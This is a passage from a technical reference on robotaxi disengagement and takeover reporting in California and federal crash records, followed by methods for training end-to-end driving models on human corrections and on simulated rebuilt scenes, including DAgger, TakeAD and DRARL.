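4. Dividing 1,213,646 miles by each end gives one disengagement per 99,000 miles at best and one per 39,000 at worst.

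The figure of 60,682 is much less precise than it looks. The same calculation gives about 17,000 to 22,000 miles for Waymo and 570 to 735 for Nuro. These ranges don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the differences between the companies. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance, and it would be just as narrow if Zoox had decided to leave out half of its takeovers.

The real uncertainty is probably wider, because disengagements tend to cluster. One badly mapped junction can cause several in a week. If Zoox's 20 events came from 10 problems that each occurred twice, the range would be about 33,000 to 127,000 miles.

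Small counts also make it hard to detect progress. Suppose Zoox's disengagements fell 30% the following year, from 20 to 14, over the same distance. If the cars were equally good in both years, chance alone would still split the 34 disengagements at least this favourably about one time in five. To prove an improvement of this size, a company needs many more miles or a more frequent event to count.

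### What California requires now

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. Instead of disengagements, companies testing with a driver must report takeovers that follow what the state calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The definition follows SAE International's, and companies must apply it in stages.

1. **Look for a malfunction.** Something in the driving system or another part of the vehicle must have gone wrong.
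2. **Check its effect on the driving.** The malfunction must prevent the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The California DMV includes cases where the system's driving is degraded or inhibited, so the system doesn't have to fail completely.
3. **Check why the driver acted.** The test driver must have taken over, or brought the car to a safe stop, in response to that failure.
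4. **Report it.** A takeover that passes all three checks goes into the company's monthly report.

A company must report a takeover prompted by a lidar failure, but it does not have to report one in which the operator brakes because a cyclist looks unsteady or takes the wheel to drive back to the depot.

In the imagined ride at the beginning of this reference, the robotaxi pulled out towards a cyclist although every sensor and computer was working. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends on how the word is interpreted. A company could argue that its software did what its engineers had built it to do, just not well enough. If the department accepts that interpretation, the new reports will omit most of what the old ones contained, since 69% of the 2021 disengagements were of this ambiguous kind and only 14% were clear faults. The department should state that a dangerous plan counts as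 degraded driving, whatever caused it.

The other new reports depend on the company's permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | No | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
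| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Immobilised cars | No | Monthly | Quarterly |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, so there has been little time for a trend to emerge.

The most valuable change, shown in the last column, is that companies with a deployment permit must now report their mileage and every immobilised car. They never had to report disengagements. If the department publishes these files as it did the old ones, anyone will be able to calculate how often a commercial robotaxi gets stuck per million miles. For a service with no operators, this is a better measure than disengagements because it is fairly clear when a car needs someone to come and move it. Companies can still influence the rate, for example by keeping their cars away from difficult streets.

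Hard-braking reports have three weaknesses. They stop when a company moves from testing to deployment, just as its cars begin to carry the most passengers. They cover only roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles an hour, which excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis meet pedestrians. The threshold of 5 m/s² is also well above the median of 3.3 m/s² in Wang and Zhou's cases of rapid closing, so a typical urgent takeover on a highway wouldn't qualify.

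### Why the state dropped precautionary takeovers

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". By the department's account, the old rule required companies to report every deactivation of automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies and others who commented on the draft asked for the new measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting events unrelated to safety. The department concluded that it would see real failures more clearly if cautious operating practices no longer affected the count.

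The department's diagnosis is mostly right, but its description of the old rule doesn't match what companies did. Waymo was already leaving out takeovers that it found harmless in simulation. That inconsistency was a large part of the problem, and the state could have fixed it by defining the term more tightly.

The change also has a safety benefit. An operator who brakes at the first doubt no longer damages the company's public record, so managers have one less reason to discourage early takeovers. But companies now have an incentive to classify a takeover as precautionary when a malfunction caused it. Outsiders will find this hard to detect because they won't see the unreported takeovers.

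The argument for keeping precautionary takeovers in the reports is that they give early warning. They happen far more often than failures or crashes, so a change in their number shows up sooner. If an update made cars hesitate at junctions, precautionary takeovers might rise from 200 a month to 300, which would be a clear signal within a month. Crashes might rise from one a year to two, which nobody could distinguish from chance. In practice, the old annual reports gave poor warning because the state published them months after the events and most of the descriptions were stock phrases. The monthly reports would have been a much better place for this information.

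A reasonable compromise would have been to record both kinds of takeover in separate columns, along with a short standard entry for what the car was about to do. Khan and colleagues proposed their list of causes as a template for such consistent reporting. Companies would have had to do some extra work, but a company that sorts its interventions properly already has the information.

### What federal crash reports add

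The federal records cover the whole country and include commercial services. Under its Standing General Order, NHTSA requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Lin and colleagues note that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several reports may describe one crash, and that some companies learn about their crashes more reliably than others. For example, a company whose cars constantly transmit data will learn of a scraped bumper that another company would miss.

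The reports also contain no mileage, and a count without mileage can be badly misleading. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. However, Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, as the fleet grew much faster than the number of crashes. NHTSA's June 2025 revision of the reporting rules may also explain some of the fall.

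Most of the crashes were minor. Of the 186 that Waymo had reported in the county by October 2026, 82 happened while its car was stopped, and just over 80% caused no apparent injury. Human drivers probably wouldn't have reported most of them, so comparing these totals with police records for ordinary cars would be unfair to robotaxis.

A fairer comparison uses only serious crashes and adjusts for mileage. Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it would expect human drivers to have had 11. If 11 is the right benchmark, chance can't plausibly explain zero. But the company chose the benchmark, and it may not represent human drivers on the same streets in the same conditions. Lin and colleagues sensibly argue that because a company is often the only one with enough mileage for such a study, it should publish its methods in enough detail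 for others to repeat the work.

Crash reports don't include the crashes that a person prevented. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by January 2026, according to Walford, and operators were on board for most of that period. The count therefore measures the system and its operators together, and can't be compared directly with a count for cars with no operator on board.

Companies can also revise their reports. Tesla first reported that a July 2025 crash caused only property damage, then revised the report to include a minor injury that required hospital treatment. Walford contrasts Tesla's filings with the detailed public accounts that Waymo and Zoox provide, although the Los Angeles Times found redacted details in Waymo's reports too. When a robotaxi hits a pole, an outsider can't tell without a description of the crash whether the software or a remote worker was driving.

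State crash reports once had a similar gap. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo had not filed a state report about a cat and a dog that its cars hit, but had filed one about a raccoon hit during a disengagement with a human at the wheel, probably because the cars were operating under different permits. The new rules require crash reports under every permit, which should close this gap.

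### What ride videos can and cannot show

Passengers' videos show details that companies leave out of their filings, such as how long a car blocked a junction or whether the operator reached for the stop button. They are also the only public evidence about many of Tesla's early interventions in Austin. The study of 2021 disengagements compared companies' reports with more than 10 hours of public road-test videos and found similar patterns of mistakes in both, so videos are a useful check on the stock phrases in the reports.

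Videos posted by passengers are no good for estimating how often interventions happen, because people are more likely to post interesting rides. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 rides include an intervention. If passengers post nine of those 10 but only one in 20 of the uneventful rides, about 15% of the videos will show an intervention, compared with 1% of the rides. The bias may be the opposite if a company gives early access to its fans, who may choose not to post rides that went badly.

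A video shows what the car did but not why, as with the Tesla that drove through a row of plastic posts in Austin. But one clear recording proves that a failure can happen, and engineers at any company can rebuild the scene in simulation to test whether their own car would do the same.

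## Training a driving model on human corrections

Engineers can train an end-to-end driving model on a company's takeover recordings. The obvious approach is imitation learning, which works to a degree. But operators often intervene late and sometimes intervene unnecessarily, so a model that copies them exactly may also learn their mistakes.

### Why copying good driving isn't enough

Suppose a model learns to steer from a thousand hours of careful human driving. The drivers stayed near the middle of the lane, so the recordings almost never show a car 60 centimetres off-centre and pointing at the kerb. Like all learned models, this one makes small errors. One error moves the car slightly to the right, where the model has fewer examples, so its next prediction is a little worse and moves the car further right. Soon the car is in a situation that no recording covers, and the model has never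 learned how to steer back.

More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in a racing game by copying a human player on a track floating in space, where a kart that drifts too far falls off. Adding more of the player's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't include recoveries from mistakes. Similarly, in a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program trained to copy the expert often stayed stuck when it ended up right against one.

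### How errors grow with the length of a trip

The classical analysis divides a trip into T steps and has the model choose an action at each one. Let ε be the chance that it chooses wrongly at any step, measured in the situations that the expert's driving covers. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car into unfamiliar situations and the model drives badly for the rest of the trip. A mistake at the first step then makes all T steps bad, and a mistake halfway through makes half of them bad. Because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, the expected number of bad steps grows in proportion to T²ε.

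The model does much better if it has also learned to recover from its own mistakes. Each mistake then adds only a limited amount to the total loss, which grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert drives from then on.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, plain imitation gives 100² × 0.001 = 10 bad steps. If u is 1, the better method gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Over 200 steps, plain imitation gives 40 and the better method 0.2. A car that replans ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, so the difference matters even on a short ride.

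The smaller figure depends on two conditions. The model has to reach the same low error rate in the awkward situations it gets into, which are probably harder than ordinary driving. The expert also has to be able to recover quickly, or u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. An expert can easily correct a drift of 20 centimetres but can't undo pulling out in front of a lorry, so for mistakes like that, the model has to learn from what a good driver would have done earlier.

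### DAgger

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the missing examples by letting the model drive.

1. An expert drives, and engineers train a first model on the recordings.
2. The model drives, and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. For every situation the model reached, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
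4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new model on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the version that performs best in validation.

In the racing game, each round used one lap of driving. After five rounds the program almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying an expert's recordings can, like DAgger, keep error growth linear if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the model is capable of matching the expert exactly, and the training objective is log loss. Under those conditions, collecting data the DAgger way has no general advantage, although they expect that it often helps in practice.

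Foster's result is harder to apply to steering because it depends on the model matching the expert's exact action with high probability. That is feasible when there are a few discrete actions to choose from, but not when the model must choose a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. They also found ways to avoid this, such as having the model commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, or training it on expert recordings varied enough to cover the states around the usual path. Takeovers provide some of that variety, since they begin where the model's driving has already gone wrong.

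### Letting the human decide when to take over

DAgger suits a computer game better than a car. In its simplest form, the expert turns a steering wheel that doesn't control the car while the model drives. People steer by feeling how the car responds, so they steer worse without that feedback. Another form switches control between the expert and the model at random, which feels to the expert like a lag in the controls and can make them overcorrect. In both forms, a partly trained model controls a real car at least some of the time, and the expert can't stop it.

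In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the model drives until a human expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety without interference, and returns control by pressing a button. Only the driving between takeover and handback goes into the training set.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a one-way, two-lane road where the test car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. The test car was real and carried a separate safety driver throughout, but the obstacles were simulated. All the methods started from the same 10,000 examples of expert driving. In the comparison on the real car, the model trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. The model trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while the one trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions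 and stayed on the road. The sample was too small to be conclusive, as Kelly and colleagues warn.

HG-DAgger also estimated when its driving model was likely to be unreliable. The model was a group of neural networks, and the difference between their outputs measured its doubt. Engineers recorded the doubt at each human takeover and set a threshold using the values from later takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was about 12 times as high when the model started from a situation above the threshold. A robotaxi could use such a threshold to decide when to slow down or request help.

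A safety operator already does most of what HG-DAgger requires, so a robotaxi company gets this kind of data from ordinary testing. But the method depends on a human who notices danger quickly. It also records nothing before the takeover, so the model learns less about avoiding dangerous situations than about recovering from them. DAgger's proof doesn't directly apply to HG-DAgger, because it assumes the expert provides an action for every situation the model reaches.

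### TakeAD

A correction shows what the expert did and also indicates that the model's action was worse. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used both pieces of information. Its end-to-end model takes images from six cameras and chooses from 4,096 possible paths. The model also chooses directly among a few settings for the accelerator, brake and steering, and the car combines the two choices.

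The expert is a program with hand-written rules that reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator.

1. The model drives simulated routes of the kinds on which it tends to crash, while the expert program runs in the background.
2. The expert takes over if it predicts a collision, or if its steering command differs from the model's by more than 0.2.
3. The expert drives for two seconds. The simulator records the camera images and both sets of commands.
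4. Engineers discard the cases in which the expert itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.
5. They train the model to imitate the expert, using the original driving data together with every takeover collected so far.
6. They then train it to rank the expert's action above its own, using only the newest takeovers.
7. The updated model goes back to step 1.

The first round produced 8,596 samples and the next four about 6,000 each. A round of training took 18 hours on six graphics processors. Keeping the original data in step 5 matters because a model trained only on emergencies may lose the ability to drive on ordinary streets.

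The imitation step trains the model to bring its probabilities for the possible actions closer to those in the combined data. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(model ‖ data), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they match.

The ranking step uses a form of preference training, a method that developers of chatbots use to make a model favour the better of two answers. Its loss is:

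loss = −log σ(β log π(expert) − β log π(model) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

Here π(expert) is the probability the model assigns to the expert's action, and π(model) is the probability it assigns to its own most probable action. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the gap between the two actions counts, and γ controls how much of a margin the expert's action should have. Both are set to 0.1. The last term only shifts the loss so that it is zero when the expert's action is the model's most probable one.

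Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to holding its speed behind a cyclist and 0.1 to slowing down, which is what the expert did. The loss is about 0.107. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.012. Once slowing down becomes the most probable action, the loss is zero and this example no longer affects training. Imitation alone would mostly raise the probability of slowing down, whereas ranking also lowers the probability of the action that caused the takeover.

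### How much each step contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the model on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes through difficult traffic. A route counts as a success if the car finishes on time without breaking a rule. The driving score also gives credit for partly completed routes.

| Training, one round | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.35% | 61.82 |
| Imitation only | 29.82% | 63.64 |
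| Ranking only | 33.18% | 63.44 |
| Both | 34.88% | 65.85 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither imitation nor ranking is enough alone. The success rates only partly support this, since ranking alone produced more than four-fifths of the gain. Adding imitation increased the number of successful routes by about four out of 220, which could easily be chance. Imitation makes a clearer difference to the driving score.

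Repeating the whole cycle helped more than perfecting one round. The success rate rose to 40.83% by the fourth round and then levelled off. On a separate set of scenes with hidden hazards that the model had not trained on, the update raised its average driving score from 68 to 77. Its average distance from recorded expert paths increased slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so a company that judged the update by how closely the model matched recordings would have rejected it.

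Liu and colleagues blame the levelling off on the original model, which detects traffic lights but doesn't recognise their colour, a flaw that corrections at red lights can't fix. The model also tended to stay still after stopping, a common problem in imitation learning, so they added a rule that made the car creep forward after 2.5 seconds if no vehicle was in front. The rule halved the number of routes that ran out of time, but the car committed more infractions. The workaround is reasonable in a simulator but would be dangerous on a street, particularly in a car that can't distinguish red lights from green ones.

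The expert is a bigger reason for caution, because its attention never lapses and it has the position of every pedestrian, including those behind a parked van. If it brakes for someone the cameras can't see, the model has to learn to brake for no visible reason. Even so, the expert completed only 83.49% of the routes. TakeAD is good evidence that ranking corrections above mistakes can work, but it doesn't show whether the method works with humans who are tired, late and inconsistent.

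### Corrections from people in a simulator

In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used corrections from human drivers. They started with a general model that answers questions about images and trained it on driving. When the model crashed or got stuck in a simulator, they replayed the scene to a person with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel, who took over when the situation became dangerous. They then trained the model on comparisons that ranked the person's action above its own, much as in TakeAD.

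The success rate rose from 20% to 50%, but this result isn't comparable with TakeAD's 40.83% because Fang and colleagues used Dev10, a small subset of Bench2Drive. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name and the round percentages suggest, the improvement was from two successes to five. Most of the models they compared against were tested on the full set.

In one case, the original model was speeding up when a pedestrian stepped out from bushes beside the road, and it hit them. The human driver slowed on reaching the bushes, before anyone was visible. After training, the model slowed in a different scene where a stopped vehicle hid a pedestrian. People can therefore teach a model to anticipate danger as well as react to it, if the recording includes the moment they became cautious.

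Fang and colleagues suspect that the model also learned their drivers' caution, because after the training it was slower and less smooth than some rivals. That is plausible, although their figures show that it drove faster and more smoothly than before the training.

### Learning from 11,162 real takeovers

The best evidence on real corrections comes from Ren and colleagues, who used recordings from production cars driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers or safety testers supervised the cars and took over when necessary. After removing faulty recordings, Ren and colleagues had 11,162 takeovers, about 186 hours of driving. Before this filtering, the causes were:

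| Cause of takeover | Share |
|---|---|
| Navigation, such as missing a turn | 35.8% |
| Lane changes | 33.5% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 22.3% |
| Braking, traffic signals and others | 8.4% |

The largest group of takeovers isn't mainly about safety. A driver may take over when the car is about to miss a turn, to avoid a detour, while a robotaxi operator might reasonably let the car go round the block. A robotaxi company should therefore expect a different mix of takeovers from its own fleet, and should not let the most frequent kind dominate the training just because it has more examples.

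The end-to-end model has about 140 million parameters and uses seven cameras and lidar. Ten times a second, it generates and ranks 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, and the car follows the start of the highest-ranked one.

In direct imitation, engineers train the model for a given moment by showing it the path the car took over the next six seconds. If the driver took over three seconds into that period, the path contains three seconds of the model's own bad driving followed by three seconds of human correction. A model that copies the whole path learns to make the mistake and then brake. If the takeover was unnecessary, the training discourages the model's original plan even though it was fine.

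### Moving the correction earlier

To compensate for late corrections, Ren and colleagues make five copies of each recorded path, with the human's manoeuvre starting 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier. For a shift of Δ seconds, the new position at time s is the recorded position at time s + Δ minus the recorded position at time Δ. The subtraction makes the path start at the car's current position.

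In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, towards a van that has broken down 45 metres ahead. The driver starts braking three seconds later, at 4 m/s², and stops 2.5 metres short of the van. If the braking is shifted one second earlier, the car stops a comfortable 12.5 metres short. If it is shifted 2.5 seconds earlier, the car stops 27.5 metres short, with no reason apparent to anyone behind it.

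Shifting can also produce a dangerous path. A right turn that starts two seconds early may cut across the pavement. In two of the four examples that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths left the drivable area. They discard shifted paths whose starting speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 m/s, or whose starting direction differs from its heading by more than 30 degrees. These limits are loose (5 m/s is 18 km/h), so the method needs a way to choose among the paths.

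### Choosing a better path

Each moment has 134 candidate paths: the recorded path, the five shifted copies, the model's 32 proposals, and three random variations of each proposal. The model's own proposals matter when the takeover was unnecessary, because one of them may have been the right path.

A second neural network scores the paths. From ordinary driving and from what the human did after taking over, it learns to give the highest score to the path closest to the recorded one. For the six seconds before a takeover, it learns to score the recorded path below the general level of the alternatives. The recording shows only that someone was unhappy with how the drive was going, but this method doesn't require anyone to decide which alternative was right.

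The training target changes only if the moment falls within the six seconds before a takeover and another path scores more than 0.1 higher than the recorded one. In a sample of the training data, this replaced 34% of the targets in those six seconds, or about one in 30 of all targets, since each recording lasts a minute. Engineers then retrain only the part of the model that proposes and ranks paths. The scoring network stays in the data centre, so the car needs no extra computing power.

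On expert driving without takeovers, the scoring network chose from 133 paths, and its choice was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path over six seconds. The closest available path was only 0.33 metres away. This inaccuracy is a good reason for the margin of 0.1, which keeps the recorded path unless the network rates another path clearly better.

### What the corrections improved

Ren and colleagues tested the updated models on difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table shows the number of scenes in which the car succeeded, calculated from their percentages.

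| Type of scene | Scenes | Original model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junctions | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turns across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

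Direct imitation helped overall and produced most of the gain in left turns and in meeting oncoming traffic. But it made the car slightly worse when another car cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle. The loss was six scenes out of 294, which may be due to chance. Even so, copying thousands of human corrections brought no improvement in half of the test. The original model already handled 87% of the cut-ins, so there was a lot of good driving that late or unnecessary corrections could have made worse.

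The refined method succeeded in 37 more scenes than direct imitation, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. In one scene, a pedestrian entered the car's path. The original model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the updated model braked earlier and harder, reaching about 3.8 m/s², and almost stopped to let the pedestrian pass.

Most of the benefit seems to depend on the longer shifts. The success rate was 75.25% with only the half-second shift and 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. Adding the two longest shifts raised it to 81.48%. (These tests used a slightly different number of scenes.) If the longer shifts do account for most of the benefit, the useful correction was often at least two seconds earlier than the one the driver made. But the sudden jump between similar settings may also mean results vary considerably between training runs, so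 a company should repeat the training several times before relying on any one setting.

Ren and colleagues also trained the scoring network with paired comparisons inspired by TakeAD, and the success rate dropped to 76.31%. This version treated the recorded path as the better one in each pair. That makes sense when a program takes over the instant it detects danger, but a human's recording contains the delay as well as the correction. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for autonomous buses, creates safe and unsafe variations of each disengagement by moving the surrounding road users, and trains the model to distinguish them. Its overall planning performance was 48.6% better than with direct retraining.

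### Applying this to a robotaxi fleet

The drivers in Ren and colleagues' study were supervising production cars rather than robotaxis. A trained operator told to take over at the first doubt will probably act earlier than an ordinary driver, and take over unnecessarily more often. A shift of 2.5 seconds may therefore be too long for robotaxi data. A company that tests its operators with planned faults already knows roughly how late they react, and could use those results to set the range of shifts for each kind of failure.

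Unnecessary corrections may be the bigger problem for robotaxis. No label marks them as unnecessary, so the scoring network has to infer from the scene that the model's plan was fine. A copy of an unnecessary stop shifted two seconds earlier is worse than the original, because it trains the car to stop for nothing that much sooner. A robotaxi company can do better by sorting its records before training. Where the operator's stated reason and a simulation both indicate that the takeover was precautionary, engineers can keep the model's plan as the target.

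The tests also leave out things that matter to passengers. The other vehicles in the reconstructed scenes follow their recorded paths and cannot react to the car. Ren and colleagues list checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, and for whether the model produced a valid path. A car that had become too cautious or missed its turn might pass these checks, although navigation caused more takeovers than anything else. Before using such a method, a company should also measure how often the updated car stops without a reason and how long its trips take.

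A model that only imitates also tends to inherit the operator's habits, even when a better response exists. In real-world navigation tests described in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the human expert usually stopped abruptly when another vehicle cut in from the side. Over nine cycles of driving and retraining, the system instead learned to go around behind the vehicle, which avoided much of the stopping. To find a response that no operator demonstrated, a model has to try alternatives and learn from the results, as in reinforcement learning. This is much safer in a simulator than on a street.

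## Rebuilding takeovers in simulation for further training

Engineers can rebuild the scene of a takeover in a simulator and let the driving model practise until it gets through safely, instead of training it to copy what the operator did. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and receives a score, called a reward, based on what happens. Training then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

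The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this later stage post-training. The stage aims for good closed-loop driving rather than a close match to recordings. A late or clumsy correction does less harm here because the recording mainly has to supply the scene. But engineers have to build a realistic simulator and express good driving as a formula.

### How DRARL finds the cause of a takeover

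A scene is only worth rebuilding if the driving model made a mistake in it, often before the takeover. Zhou and colleagues designed DRARL to find the cause of a takeover automatically and build practice scenes around it.

1. The car saves the positions and speeds of itself and everyone nearby for the seconds before the disengagement, along with the street map.
2. For each road user, a prediction network generates 1,000 plausible positions one second ahead. The network has learned only from situations that the driving model met in its own earlier training.
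3. The software compares these positions with where the road user really went. If that position had a probability below 0.01%, the software treats the behaviour as new to the driving model.
4. The first such moment marks the start of the cause, and the disengagement marks its end. If nobody did anything unusual, the software discards the takeover as casual.
5. The software builds varied scenes around the cause. In some runs, the road user repeats the recorded behaviour and then reacts to the car. In others, the road user starts reacting to the car at the moment the cause would have begun, so the danger usually doesn't occur.
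6. The driving model practises in both kinds of run, with rewards for speed and progress and a penalty for collisions.

In one case, the network predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up, and the cause of the takeover began at that point. The runs without danger matter because a model trained only on pedestrians who rush out might learn to stop for every pedestrian.

Zhou and colleagues drew on 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking driver cut in sharply. They trained on about five cases of each kind and tested on all of them. One baseline was trained on exact replays of the recordings. Another used DRARL's method but picked the start of the cause at random. The "stuck" figures below are the remainder after subtracting collisions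 and successful passes.

| Training | Crossing: collided / passed / stuck | Cut-in: collided / passed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | 45% / 55% / 0% | 42% / 58% / 0% |
| Random start | 12% / 49% / 39% | 35% / 50% / 15% |
| DRARL | 0% / 82% / 18% | 6% / 81% / 13% |

DRARL prevented nearly all the collisions after training on very few cases. Zhou and colleagues also say it keeps the car from becoming too cautious, but this is only partly true, because the car got stuck in about one crossing in six. When they started the training scenes at the moment of the takeover, the model hardly improved, which fits Ren and colleagues' results with earlier corrections.

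Zhou and colleagues tested the sorting on 2,400 moments of ordinary driving, used as stand-ins for casual takeovers. The software correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them, and in 99.7% when it ignored everyone more than 20 metres away. Real casual takeovers may be harder to recognise, because something usually made the operator nervous.

A bigger problem is that DRARL defines a cause as unusual behaviour by other people, so it could discard a takeover in which the robotaxi pulled out towards a cyclist who was riding normally. A company should therefore check the discarded cases against the operator's stated reason and a counterfactual simulation before deleting them.

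### Rebuilding what the sensors recorded

DRARL's driving model receives exact positions, but an end-to-end model needs camera images and often lidar data. The simulator has to produce what those sensors would have recorded from wherever the simulated car goes.

A common technique is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has its own position, size, orientation, transparency and colour, and the colour can change with the viewing angle. In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues rebuilt scenes this way from recorded drives.

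1. They cut out a clip from three seconds before the key moment to eight seconds after it, and lengthened it if the car had moved less than 50 metres.
2. Using boxes that mark each road user's position, they separated moving objects from the road and buildings.
3. They adjusted the blobs until pictures of them matched the camera images. Lidar measurements kept surfaces at the right distance.
4. They could then move or remove a vehicle, place the simulated car somewhere new, and render what its cameras would see there.

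The same kind of reconstruction can supply lidar data. Ren and colleagues tested their models on a platform that renders both camera images and lidar points from the simulated car's new position.

The simulated images are good near the recorded path and get worse further away. If the real car passed to the right of a parked lorry, its cameras did not record the lorry's far side. A simulated car that swings left may see smears or holes there, and the model could learn to react to these flaws instead of to the lorry.

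Takeover recordings have this problem at the most important moment, because after the takeover they follow the human's path. If the operator stopped ten metres before a crossing, the cameras did not record the crossing up close, but the simulator needs those views to show what would happen if the model kept driving. Engineers can end a practice run once the car strays too far from the recorded path. A robotaxi company can also fill some gaps with recordings from other cars that drove the same street.

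Developers can also generate the video with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will continue. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two such models on dashcam footage from just before real accidents, and both did poorly at predicting how the collisions would unfold. One reason is that the training recordings contain few crashes, because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts early.

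### World Engine

Li and colleagues started from simulated failures rather than takeovers. They ran a trained driving model on recorded drives in a simple simulator and picked out the scenes in which its planned path hit something or left the road. This method finds failures that no operator had to correct, and a company could add its takeover recordings to the same collection of scenes.

They rebuilt each of these scenes and used a second model to generate varied paths for the surrounding road users. Engineers can steer this model towards a near-collision or a sudden cut-in, and one scene can yield hundreds of variations. They then trained the driving model in these scenes, rewarding it for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe distance, making progress and driving smoothly. A penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour helped it keep its ordinary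 driving skills.

In the public version of the experiment, the search found 5,340 difficult scenes. Li and colleagues tested the results on 288 other difficult scenes, each four seconds long. A test counted as a success if the car did not collide with anything or drive off the road.

| Further training | Success rate | Progress score | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
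| Ordinary recordings | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Difficult recordings | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Practice without the traffic model | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full method | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

Training on synthetic replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method, but it cut the progress score by about 30%. A car can avoid trouble for four seconds by hardly moving, so the success rate alone would have overstated how well this model drove. Adding the traffic model also reduced progress, so some of the resulting gain in success rate may also come from more cautious driving.

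Li and colleagues estimate that matching the gain with recordings alone would have taken about 14 times as much data. They extrapolated this from models trained on at most about twice the base model's data, so the exact multiple is doubtful.

They also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5%, collisions at junctions by 24.1%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. Collisions also fell in ordinary scenes, by 13.2% with moving objects and 20% with stationary ones. The 45.5% on the project's front page is the best of six results.

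The road test covered about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The updated model drove a 65-kilometre route of motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70-kilometre route through ordinary streets once at night. It needed no interventions, while the original model needed one because it tried to accelerate as another car merged in front of it. The test shows that the updated model can drive a real car, but gives very little evidence about whether the update made the car safer. A car that needed an intervention every 70 kilometres on average would have about a 6% chance of completing the test without one.

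The traffic model imitates pedestrians and cyclists less well than cars, which is a serious weakness for a robotaxi in a city centre. Repeating the whole process made the smaller, public model unstable. Li and colleagues suspect that it had too little capacity to learn from more corrections, but they haven't shown that a larger model would remain stable.

### Adding hazards, and leaving them out

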